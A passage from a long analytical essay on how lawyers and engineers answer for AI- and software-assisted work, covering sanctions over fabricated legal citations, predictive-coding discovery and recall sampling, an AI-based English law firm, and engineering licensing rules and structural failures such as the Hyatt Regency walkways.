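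The number of decisions can also rise because courts catch more of the fakes. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and he notes that the total number of fake citations must be larger. Detection has probably improved, since judges know what to look for and Charlotin has built an automated checker. But better detection is unlikely to explain a rise from seven Canadian decisions to 80 in a single year, and the Oregon Court of Appeals says it is receiving more filings with fabricated authorities.

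Lawyers also use AI more than they used to, so the share of AI-assisted briefs with invented cases could be falling while the number of briefs with invented cases rises. To find out, someone would have to run the same checker on a random sample of filings from each year and determine which ones lawyers wrote with AI.

The totals also include people who represent themselves. In OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026), Ankur Doshi, general counsel of the Oregon State Bar, says that both they and lawyers submit fabricated citations, often without knowing the cases are fake. People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose, so their filings provide little evidence of whether professional discipline works.

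Larger fines may not help much with the lawyers either. Suppose a lawyer can look up 15 citations in a quarter of an hour. On Oregon's scale, 15 fakes would cost her $7,500, so with a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught, her expected fine would be $375, while skipping the check would save perhaps $75 worth of her time. A lawyer who skips it probably hasn't made this calculation and doesn't expect to find anything wrong, so software that looked up every citation before filing might protect her better than a higher fine.

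### Lawyers who did not write the brief

When a lawyer doesn't check citations, others have to. The judges in *Whiting* had to verify every citation, and Doshi notes that the opposing side may face higher legal fees. Some courts now expect opponents to catch fake citations. In *Noland*, the California court fined the lawyer responsible $10,000 in September 2025 but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not noticed the fabrications until the court did. Two months later, a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's citations, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. The court did not sanction him, because he had cited no fake cases.

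In March 2026, a California appeal court ruled in a dispute between former partners over a dog. The woman's lawyer had cited two fake cases in a letter. The man's lawyer did not notice and later put the same cases into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The man appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on fictitious law. The appeal court agreed that this was an error but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

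Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it was "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. Rule 11 supports him, since it holds the lawyer who presents a paper responsible for it. The ruling about the dog is easier to defend than his objection suggests, because the man's lawyer had submitted the fake cases herself. In *Noland*, the California court withheld a benefit rather than imposing a penalty.

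Murphy, the local counsel in Oregon, had not signed the briefs. He took a cursory look at the first one three days after Brigandi filed it and did not review the later ones. Clarke found this a wilful breach of a local rule that requires local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in the case, and ordered Murphy to pay $14,205.66. But Clarke added that local counsel do not ordinarily have to check the lead lawyer's citations. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with a local lawyer who said he had received a brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found that all three lawyers had breached the conduct rules but sanctioned only the other two.

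### How much checking is enough

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules of conduct most US states follow in some form, addressed lawyers' use of generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion applies existing duties of competence, candour and supervision, and how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarizes. The ABA expects lawyers to carefully review anything they submit to a court to ensure that their assertions are not false.

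Later guidance on court filings leaves less to the lawyer's judgment. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit told lawyers to check that every citation is accurate. UNC Law Library reports that one state's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The federal court for northern Texas requires lawyers who use generative AI to disclose it on the first page of the brief. Readers then know to be careful, but disclosure does not make the citations more accurate.

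These rules work best against invented cases, which are the easiest errors to find. A lawyer can confirm in half an hour that 30 cases exist, but reading them to see whether they support her argument takes ten hours at 20 minutes each. Howe's brief would have passed a check that its cases were real. So would some of the replacement citations that one of the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* offered after the court questioned his brief. He cited a real case, *Udo*, to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. According to the order's text on FindLaw, *Udo* mentions such reports only once, to say that those in an earlier case had "little probative value". The judges concluded that besides checking that citations are real and roughly on point, a competent lawyer "must also read and reason", as quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

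A lawyer has to search the law again to be confident that the AI has not missed a better precedent, and this can take as long as doing the research without AI. Checking is even harder when the legal question is difficult. Bush cites the observation that AI is more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports the point, so a fake citation can be a sign of a weak argument, which deleting the citation, as Brigandi did, does not fix.

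Courts rarely punish omissions. The ABA's model rules require a lawyer to disclose any directly contrary precedent she knows of from the controlling jurisdiction if her opponent has not. A lawyer who doesn't know of a precedent because her AI tool missed it has not breached that duty. Her client could sue for malpractice, but would have to prove that a competent lawyer would have found the precedent and that it would have changed the result.

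In litigation, the other side has a strong incentive to look for a precedent that the filing left out, and the judge may know of it. This gives the client some protection against an omission that her own lawyer could not easily detect. A client who asks whether a contract is enforceable has no such protection, because no opponent or judge reads the advice before she acts on it.

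## Lawyers who certify document searches they have not read

A lawyer can't read every email in a large company the way she can look up every case in her brief. During discovery in US litigation, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests, and a single lawsuit can involve millions of documents. A lawyer has to sign for the result, and since 2012 American courts have let her do so after software has sorted the documents, although no human has read most of those it rejected.

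### What the signature covers

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every response to a discovery request. She certifies that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is not unreasonably burdensome given what is at stake. As under Rule 11, she certifies this only to the best of her knowledge, "formed after a reasonable inquiry". According to Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*, the committee that drafted the rule explained that she vouches for "a reasonable effort" to see that her client has provided all the responsive documents he has. The court in *Taylor v. Trigeno* noted that the rule also encourages judges to impose sanctions to deter evasive responses.

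The lawyer does not certify that the search found everything. The rule's words "complete and correct" apply only to initial disclosures, which include the witnesses and exhibits that a party may use to support its own case. This difference mattered in the first ruling to approve predictive coding, software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and applies them to the rest.

### Three million emails at a public relations firm

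Five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its US public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had to search about three million emails. It estimated that review would cost $5 a document, or about $15 million to read them all. Both sides accepted predictive coding in principle but disagreed about how MSL should use it. The dispute went to Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in Manhattan who had recently published an article in favour of the method. His ruling, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), describes the procedure in detail.

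First, lawyers label examples. MSL's senior lawyers marked a random sample of 2,399 emails as relevant or irrelevant. They added emails they had picked by judgment or found through keyword searches, including about 4,000 found with keywords the plaintiffs suggested. The software then uses these examples to score every other email from 0 to 100 by how likely it is to be relevant. MSL planned seven further rounds. In each round, its lawyers would read at least 500 more emails to see whether the software was still finding new kinds of relevant material.

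Someone must then choose a cut-off score. Lawyers read the emails above it before handing them over, and set aside the rest. MSL wanted to stop at the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, which would have cost $200,000 to review. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails ranked lower. As a last step, MSL would read a random sample of 2,399 rejected emails to see what the software had missed. It agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged email its lawyers read while training and testing the software, along with its label.

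The plaintiffs objected that Peck had given MSL's lawyers unlawful "cover" for certifying that their production was complete. He replied that they had misread Rule 26(g), and that with over three million emails no lawyer could honestly certify completeness, whatever search method she used. They also complained that nobody had decided in advance how many relevant emails the final sample could contain before the search counted as a failure. Peck thought it was too early to decide, because several emails that merely repeated known facts might not matter, while a single "hot" one might mean retraining the software. The district judge, Andrew Carter, upheld Peck's orders that April, according to eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

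Peck's best argument was that the older methods were worse than lawyers believed. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area. They thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the average was 20%. A later study found only 70 to 75% agreement between human reviewers. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that software-assisted reviews, in which people read an average of only 1.9% of the documents, could be more accurate than exhaustive human reading. Lawyers had been signing for poor searches for decades, and they could not have known the searches were poor without checking a sample.

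### Counting what the software missed

Precision is the share of documents marked relevant that actually are. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the software marked. Software could achieve perfect recall by marking everything, or high precision by marking only the most obvious documents, so a lawyer needs both figures.

Suppose the software sorts 1,000,000 documents and marks 120,000 as relevant. Lawyers read those and find that 96,000 are relevant, which is a precision of 80%. They then read a random sample of 3,000 from the other 880,000 and find 15 relevant documents, or 0.5%. At that rate the software missed about 4,400 documents:

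Recall = 96,000 / (96,000 + 4,400) ≈ 96%

The sample may have contained unusually few or unusually many relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for 15 in 3,000 runs from about 0.28% to 0.82%, or 2,500 to 7,300 missed documents. Recall is therefore between about 93% and 97.5%. Apart from the training examples, the lawyers have read 123,000 documents instead of a million. At MSL's $5 per document, that costs $615,000 instead of $5 million.

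The sample hardly needs to grow with the collection. The mining company Rio Tinto and its rival Vale agreed on a formula for its size, which Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, attached to his ruling:

n = X²NP(1 − P) / [ME²(N − 1) + X²P(1 − P)]

Here n is the sample size, N is the number of documents, P is the expected share that are relevant, ME is the margin of error, and X is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If nobody can estimate P, the parties use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of two percentage points, the sample is 2,395 documents for a collection of one million and only 2,399 for three million.

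But that margin applies to the share of relevant documents in the pile the lawyers sampled, and recall also depends on how many relevant documents the software found. If it had found only 4,400 instead of 96,000, an estimate of 4,400 missed documents would mean it had missed half the relevant documents. A lawyer who tells her opponent that 99.5% of the rejected documents were irrelevant has therefore said little about the quality of her search. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* had some reason to want a standard fixed in advance.

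### Who chooses the method and who can challenge it

In *Rio Tinto*, Peck wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would allow predictive coding if the party producing the documents wanted to use it. He warned against holding the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human readers, because parties would avoid it if they had to spend the money it saved on legal arguments.

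Judges still disagreed about whether the other side could insist on seeing the labelled examples. Judge Cote, who decided the WorldCom case, had required a party to share them in 2012. A judge in a case about hip implants found no authority to do so, though he suggested that the company reconsider its refusal. Sharing the examples can be useful because software trained on mislabelled ones may repeat the mistakes across the whole collection. In a dispute between Bridgestone and IBM, the parties told the judge in January 2015 that some examples labelled irrelevant had turned out to be relevant. Peck noted that an opponent could also test a search without seeing the examples, by asking for an estimate of recall, looking for gaps in the documents received, or having someone check samples of the rejected documents.

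In *Hyles v. City of New York et al* (Peck, 2016), Pauline Hyles, an employee of the city's finance department, said that the city had demoted her and replaced her with a white man. Her lawyers asked Judge Peck to make the city search its documents with predictive coding instead of the keywords it preferred. He agreed that predictive coding was generally cheaper and better, and said he would have liked the city to use it, but he refused to order it. The city's results had to be "reasonable and proportional", but it did not have to use the best tool. It might have to search again if Hyles later showed that the results were deficient.

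Peck added that it might one day be unreasonable to refuse the software. Learned Hand had reasoned similarly about the tugs without radios. A lawyer who insisted on reading everything herself could then have to explain her choice.

### What a sample can't catch

A sampling check works well here because a lawyer who reads an email can usually tell whether it is relevant. Her mistakes have a limited effect on the estimate. Suppose the 3,000 sampled documents in the example contained 20 relevant ones and she overlooked five. The software would have missed about 5,900 documents instead of 4,400, and its recall would be 94% instead of 96%.

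Specialists who re-read a sample of the brain scans the AI tool had cleared might miss the same early tumours it did and count its mistakes as successes, however large the sample. The hospital would have to follow up the patients instead, and would learn the tool's error rate months or years later.

Sampling is also a poor way to find one decisive document. If a single email among the 880,000 rejected documents would prove the plaintiff's case, a random sample of 3,000 has about a one-in-290 chance of including it. Recall of 96% offers little reassurance, because it counts every relevant document equally and the decisive one may be unlike the rest. For example, a manager who knows he is discriminating may avoid the words that appear in the labelled examples.

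The opponent may have another way to find such a document. Hyles said that she had emailed a complaint of discrimination to Annie Long in human resources. The city denied that the complaint existed and did not want to search Long's files. Peck ruled that he would allow a targeted search of Long's files if the complaint turned up in Hyles's own emails. Hyles knew what to look for because, by her account, she had written the email, but a plaintiff who has never heard of the decisive email depends on the search.

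### Searches by language models

Peck's three rulings came before lawyers could use large language models for this work. A lawyer can give such a model a written description of what counts as relevant instead of labelling thousands of examples. In 2012 Peck said he might be less interested in the science behind a vendor's "black box" than in whether it achieved high recall and precision. Lawyers can test this for a language model the same way as for the older software, by checking a random sample of the documents it rejected.

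The argument over sharing labelled examples is likely to become one over sharing instructions. An opponent who saw the instructions could object that they define relevance too narrowly. The lawyer who wrote them could object to sharing them because they reveal her private thinking about the case, as some lawyers already do with labelled examples.

A lawyer can also easily reword written instructions until the model's decisions match hers on a particular set of documents, but the model's score on that set will then overstate how well it does on the rest. Rio Tinto's plan guarded against a similar problem by keeping a random control set out of the software's training and testing a further sample of rejected documents at the end. A lawyer using a language model would likewise need to test it on a sample she had not used to write the instructions.

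### Garfield, an AI-based law firm in England

The law firm Garfield.Law uses AI to write legal documents for its clients and help them sue, whereas discovery software sorts documents that other people wrote. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025 and described it as the first purely AI-based firm that the SRA had allowed to provide regulated legal services. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a physicist, founded the firm to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court.

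A client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor is solvent, and advises whether the client has a case. It can then draft a reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, answer the debtor's reply, issue a claim and prepare the papers for trial, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The client must approve each step. The system cannot propose case law, which removes the most obvious way it could invent citations.

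The SRA said that named solicitors at Garfield, which must also carry insurance, would be responsible "for all the system outputs and for anything that goes wrong". This responsibility is broader than the one in Rule 26(g), under which an American lawyer answers for how she conducted a search and can miss a document without breaching the rule. Garfield's solicitors answer for every letter, including any they never read. It is less clear whether the SRA would discipline a solicitor over a bad letter if he had a sound system for catching errors.

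Young planned to check every document the system generated at first, then move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in them. Utah has set up a similar staged review for AI prescription renewals. Garfield's prices help explain Young's plan. If a solicitor's time costs £100 an hour, spending five minutes reading a letter before action costs £8.33, which is more than the client pays for the letter. Garfield had about 15 people at its launch, including four solicitors and a barrister, so checking every document would also have limited how many clients it could take.

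In June 2026 Garfield reported its first win at trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, had claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that the judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed a counterclaim after a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court. She paid about £400 in fees, according to Legal Cheek, while her opponent came with a solicitor and a barrister. Garfield's software did most of the preparation, including the witness statements. A barrister, Dominic Li, presented the case and called the documents "more than sufficient" for the trial.

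Accounts of how much human checking took place are harder to reconcile. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writes that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial. That is wrong if Young was still reading every document. If he had moved to checking only a sample, it could be true of this case and consistent with the plan he had described, though the SRA had said the firm would have supervision and monitoring in place. The Law Gazette quotes Young as stressing that "AI did not replace the judge, the barrister or the legal system".

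Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* contrasts Garfield's success with *Munir*, an English judgment warning lawyers that they would probably be referred to the SRA if they failed to supervise the use of AI properly. More firms will have to decide what proper supervision means. Rose's *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (2026) reports that Lawfairy completed its first case for a consumer in November 2026, for a Swiss national who obtained a UK visa. Two weeks later, Conclusive Legal opened with SRA approval to offer litigation at fixed prices. It uses AI but calls itself "human first", according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

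A solicitor who samples Garfield's letters can compare each one with the invoice and the contract, so he is in much the same position as a lawyer reading sampled emails. If he samples by risk, reading mainly difficult cases such as those with a counterclaim, he will probably catch more mistakes per hour than he would by sampling at random, but he can't assume the error rate he finds there applies to all cases. To estimate the overall rate, he would also need to read some ordinary cases chosen at random.

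The solicitor would also have to sample cases in which Garfield told people they had no claim. A debtor who receives a demand for money he doesn't owe has every reason to complain. But a plumber who is wrongly told that his claim is too old may give up, leaving no letter for the solicitor to check and no opponent to point out the mistake.

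## Engineers who seal designs produced by software

A solicitor can sample Garfield's letters because they are short and similar, and one bad letter does limited harm. An engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge has to get that bridge right, however well her software has done on others. US states also require her to have had responsible charge of the design, so she declares more by sealing the drawings than a lawyer does about a document search.

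### What a seal certifies

Under the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Rules of Professional Engineering Practice*, an engineer who certifies something states that she did the engineering herself or had responsible charge of it. She certifies it based on her "knowledge, information, and belief", in accordance with applicable standards of practice, and does not guarantee the result. A failed beam therefore does not by itself make her certificate false, but sealing drawings she had no part in does, even if the building never fails.

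The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) drafts model laws for the state licensing boards that belong to it. Under a definition proposed in its *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), a seal would similarly represent "that the professional is in responsible control of the sealed document".

California defines that control in *Responsible Charge*, rule 404.1 of the California Code of Regulations. The engineer must make the engineering decisions, or review and approve them before anyone carries them out. The rule covers decisions that could endanger life, health, property or public welfare, such as which alternatives to compare, which design standards and materials to use, and how to test the finished work. Before adopting design criteria or technical recommendations from other people, she must determine whether those apply to her project.

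Under the rule, an engineer who signs must also be able to answer questions from other licensed engineers who are competent in her field, in enough detail to "leave little question" about her technical knowledge of the work. They might ask why she chose a material or a method of analysis. Her answers must show that she made or approved the decisions and knew enough about the project to do so, but they do not have to persuade the other engineers that she was right.

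Suppose an AI system proposes a steel truss for a roof, and another engineer asks why one diagonal bar is half as thick as its neighbours. The engineer sealing the design has a good answer if she can point to an analysis in which that bar carries little force and explain which snow and wind loads she assumed, but not if she can only say that the software chose it. California's rule doesn't require her to repeat the software's calculations, so its test is closer to reviewing the basis of a design than to verifying the design independently.

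California lets an engineer take responsible charge of a design she did not begin when the first engineer is unavailable or the project adapts an earlier design to a new site. She must exercise the same control over the design, and be able to answer the same questions about it, as if she had begun it. An engineer who adopts an AI system's design could argue that she is doing much the same. However, the first engineer generally remains responsible for his own work after a successor takes over, whereas a design produced by an AI system has no first engineer to question.

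Engineers may also rely on parts they did not design. In Colorado, an engineer who specifies a mass-produced pump or a prefabricated truss is responsible for choosing the right one, but not for the manufacturer's design. This is justified reliance, much like an auditor's use of a specialist, but the engineer has less duty to examine how the part was designed. The exception would not cover an AI system's design for a particular building, because it applies only to items that a manufacturer makes in multiple units. An engineer must still design any system of such parts for a specific use.

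### What licensing boards and societies say about AI

Texas was early to apply these ideas to AI, after licensees sent its board many inquiries. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool like other software and advises engineers not to rely on it "without oversight and review". The board says they should review its outputs to ensure they are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, and should not use it for projects outside their existing competence.

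North Carolina chose stricter wording in July 2025. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from the state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, requires an engineer who uses AI to keep direct control, oversee all input data, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". A later passage is slightly softer and refers to results that the engineer can understand, replicate and, "if necessary", reproduce. In training slides titled *Rules of Professional Conduct*, the board's assistant executive director, Evans (2026), wrote more bluntly, "Work must be reproducible without AI".

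NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 in 2025, and the Idaho board circulated it to licensees in January 2026 with a letter headed *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, engineers must critically assess what an AI system produces, "performing independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability before implementation". The results should be verifiable, with a record of methods, data sources and assumptions. North Carolina's test concerns what the engineer could do without the AI, while the position statement concerns what she has done to check its output. A competent engineer could meet North Carolina's test without looking at the output, although the state separately requires her to review it.

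The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary association, examined the question through an invented case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer, called Engineer A, uses one AI tool to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and another to draw plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A checks the report against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

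The society's ethics board had no objection in principle to the AI-drafted report, but it faulted Engineer A for uploading the client's private information without permission and leaving out technical citations. It also found that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. Under the society's definition, which the board quoted, an engineer must be actively engaged "from conception to completion", and reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

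Read strictly, that definition would stop an engineer from sealing any design that an AI system produced in one go, however carefully she checked it afterwards. It is stricter than California's rule, which accepts decisions that she reviewed and approved. The ethics board read the definition less strictly. Engineer A had supplied the information for the report, refined the AI's draft with a few prompts and checked it thoroughly, and the board thought this kept the report under Engineer A's direction and control.

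California's rule is a regulation that binds every engineer who practises there. The four texts on AI have less force. North Carolina's guidelines rest on a binding rule, which forbids an engineer to seal work unless she was in responsible charge of it. That rule requires her to have full professional knowledge of the work and be able to answer questions about it, but does not mention reproducing results. If the board disciplined an engineer only for failing the reproduction test, she could argue that it had added a requirement without amending the rule. The board would presumably reply that someone who cannot reproduce a result lacks full knowledge of it. Evans reminds licensees that they bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge.

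The Texas opinion also points to existing rules and concludes that they are adequate. Idaho's letter tells engineers that the position statement is not part of Idaho law or rule, and NSPE can't take away anyone's licence. Non-binding texts can still matter in a negligence case, because an expert witness may cite them as evidence of what competent engineers do. The American Council of Engineering Companies, which represents engineering firms, seems to have had this in mind when it included a disclaimer in its *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) that they do not establish "any facet of a design professional's standard of care".

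Canadian regulators have also published advice, including APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) in Alberta and Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2025). Britain's building services engineers issued a position statement in November 2026, according to *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* (Traviss, 2026). The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors went further by imposing requirements on its members and regulated firms from March 2026, as Connected World reported. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill for a model policy covering licensed professionals in general, according to *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros* (Woolston, 2026).

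None of the four US texts specifies which AI products are good enough for an engineer to use. The council of US architects' registration boards considers evaluating particular tools outside its mission and expertise, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (2024). American engineers and architects mostly have to judge the tools themselves, whereas doctors in England can consult NICE's assessments of diagnostic systems.

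### Designs too complex to redo by hand

North Carolina's test is less strict than it first appears, because it excludes only AI programs. An engineer can still use conventional structural software, which applies known equations to a model of the building. She could hardly design a modern tower without it. But it is unclear what "reproducing the output" means when the output is a design.

Suppose an AI system compares 500,000 possible layouts for a stadium roof and recommends one that needs 15% less steel. If conventional software takes ten minutes to analyse a layout, repeating the search would take one computer about nine and a half years, and the engineer might still arrive at a different layout that was just as good. Checking whether the recommended layout is strong enough would take only ten minutes of computing, plus the time to build the model and study the results. The test therefore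 forbids this use of AI if the engineer must be able to find the same design again, but allows it if analysing the recommended layout counts as reproducing the output.

The second reading makes more sense. The public needs the roof to stand up, and doesn't much care whether another layout would have used even less steel. This reading also fits how engineers have long worked, often finding designs by intuition or trial and error and then proving them by calculation.

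Even on that reading, North Carolina would forbid some designs. An AI system might learn from thousands of instrumented buildings to predict how far a new one will settle into soft clay, more accurately than any existing formula. The engineer could calculate the settlement with an existing formula, but she could not reproduce the system's answer when the two differed. She would have to design for the formula's figure or find a conventional way to derive the system's. A medical board with the same rule would forbid the doctor with the brain scan to rely on her tool in exactly those cases where it detects tumours that she can't see.

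Texas would seem to allow the settlement prediction if the engineer reviewed it, but she would struggle to "ensure" its accuracy. Position Statement 6.10 is more permissive because it does not specify what counts as an independent check. She could compare the system's past predictions with measured settlements, or load the ground before building and measure how much it settles. Such a physical test can be excellent evidence about a design that nobody knows how to recalculate. North Carolina's wording does not count such a test, which seems a mistake.

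The best argument for the stricter test is that an engineer who couldn't do the work herself may not notice when the software's answer is absurd. Three well-known failures from before AI suggest how much of the work she needs to be able to do.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways, 1981

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways with a combined weight of 142,000 pounds fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186 (*Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors*, Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988). Investigators traced the collapse to the connections between the fourth-floor walkway's beams and the steel rods that held them up (Hoke, 2007).

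The structural engineers, GCE International, had drawn long rods that ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor beams and down to the second-floor walkway. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod held the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod hung from that beam and held the second-floor walkway. As a result, the nut under each fourth-floor beam carried the weight of two walkways instead of the one it would have carried in the original design.

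Anyone who sketched the connection and worked out what hung from each nut would have seen that the load had doubled. According to Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, neither Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, nor Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, reviewed the fabricator's drawings of the change. A technician checked sizes and materials, although the firm's policy called for a closer look at connections with no backup.

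Spotting the change would not have been quite enough, because someone also had to calculate what the connections could hold. That is routine work for a structural engineer, but nobody at GCE had done it. *Engineers' Liability* (1985) notes that the National Bureau of Standards tested pieces from the wreckage and concluded that the most probable cause was insufficient load capacity in the connections. The Bureau also found that the original arrangement would have fallen well short of the city's building code.

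The engineers had a second chance to check the design. Part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction in October 1979, and Gillum promised the owner a thorough design check of every member in the roof. A timeline in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* records that the engineers then assured the owner and architect that the whole atrium was safe.

Missouri's licensing board brought proceedings against Duncan, Gillum and GCE in 1984. After a 27-day hearing and 442 pages of findings that all three had been grossly negligent, they lost their licences. They appealed, arguing among other things that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The Court of Appeals held that an engineer remained responsible for work he delegated. Gillum was answerable for what he had sealed even though Duncan had run the project.

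*Alternate Theories of Liability* describes how plaintiffs' lawyers have since tried to build on the case by arguing that an engineer owes damages simply because her seal is on the drawings. *Duncan* was about licences, so it supports that argument only indirectly. California's rule also expressly separates responsible charge from financial liability.

### The Hartford Civic Center, 1978, and Sleipner A, 1991

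No computer was to blame for the Hyatt collapse, but engineers had used one to analyse the roof of an arena in Hartford, Connecticut, and had told the city that using it would save money. The roof, an unusual grid of steel bars covering about two and a half acres, collapsed under snow early on January 18, 1978, a few hours after some 5,000 people had watched a basketball game beneath it. The arena was empty and nobody was hurt.

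The program had correctly analysed the wrong roof. The engineers' model assumed that braces held the long top bars steady at their midpoints, but the braces in the actual roof did not do so for many of them. A slender bar under compression buckles at a load of about:

P = π²EI / L²

E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the distance between the points where the bar is braced. Without the midpoint brace, L doubles and the bar can carry only a quarter as much load. An engineer could have found the mistake in an afternoon by comparing the drawing of the brace with the model and doing this calculation for one bar.

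There was also a warning during construction, when the roof sagged about twice as much as the computer had predicted. When people on the site raised this, the engineers replied that some difference between theory and reality was to be expected. The city usually asked for an outside review of the design for projects of that size, but it did not ask for one here. The lawsuits were settled about six years later, so no court decided which of the parties should have caught the error.

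Sleipner A was a gas platform for the Norwegian part of the North Sea. In August 1991 its contractor was testing the hollow concrete base by lowering it into a fjord near Stavanger when a wall cracked. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up on the bottom. The crew escaped. The loss was roughly $700 million.

The designers had relied on finite element analysis, in which software divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. The pieces were too large and badly shaped near the corners where the walls met, so the program underestimated the shear force there by almost half. The steel reinforcement at those corners was also too short. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres. It had failed at about 65.

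A hand calculation would have exposed the error. At 65 metres, seawater pushes on each square metre of wall with a force of about 650 kilonewtons. A wall that spans four metres therefore carries 2,600 kilonewtons per metre of height, with 1,300 at each end. A program that reported only 700 would have to be wrong, however it worked internally. The contractor's engineers designed much of the replacement by hand because they could not wait for new computer results.

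Norway does not use American-style seals, so no engineer could have had one revoked. The companies and their insurers seem to have settled the cost among themselves.

These checks look more effective in hindsight because investigators already knew which bar or wall to examine. In 1990 a Sleipner engineer would have had hundreds of possible calculations to do and no reason to start with that corner. The checks would also miss subtler mistakes. Still, in all three cases an engineer could have caught a fatal error without redoing the whole design, and the engineers involved presumably had the ability. They would have passed North Carolina's reproduction test, and the structures would still have failed. Position Statement 6.10 comes closer to addressing this problem because it requires engineers to actually perform independent checks.

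Engineers can check a design against a physical figure, such as the weight of a walkway or the pressure of the sea. Any correct design must allow for that figure, however the software produced it. The doctor with the brain scan has no comparable way to check the tool's answer.

### Checks by a second engineer

In some countries, someone other than the person who seals the design makes these checks. In Germany, a *Prüfingenieur* (checking engineer) examines the structural calculations and drawings of all but simpler buildings, usually on behalf of the building authority. The state recognizes these engineers individually after testing their experience and knowledge. They normally make their own calculations to compare with the designer's, and often inspect the work on site.

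The building's owner pays the checker according to an official scale that rises with the value and difficulty of the structure, so a checker can't win business by offering to check less for a lower price. The fee is very roughly 1% of the cost of the structure. If a collapse costs ten times as much as the structure did, checking would have to prevent one collapse in every thousand buildings to pay for itself on that ground alone. Collapses are rarer than that, so much of the benefit must come from saving lives and from catching smaller defects, such as cracks and leaks. It also makes sense to exempt simple houses.

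Britain adopted independent checks for major bridges after several steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction around 1970. The current system sorts highway structures by difficulty. Another engineer in the same group can check a simple bridge, and a separate team in the same firm can check a more complicated one. The most complex or unusual structures need a Category 3 check, in which a different firm does its own analysis from the drawings without using the designer's calculations. The two firms resolve any disagreement, and each signs a certificate.

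Clients negotiate the price of a Category 3 check, and repeating the analysis of a complex bridge is expensive. Suppose the design of a £20 million bridge costs £1 million and the check costs a quarter of that. The check then adds 1.25% to the price of the bridge, which is not far from the German figure.

A checking firm could have caught the Hartford and Sleipner errors if it had built its own model. If it had reused the designers' model of Hartford's roof, it would also have assumed braces that did not exist. Even a Category 3 checker works to the same agreed statement of loads, standards and methods of analysis as the designer, so both can miss a wrong assumption in that statement.

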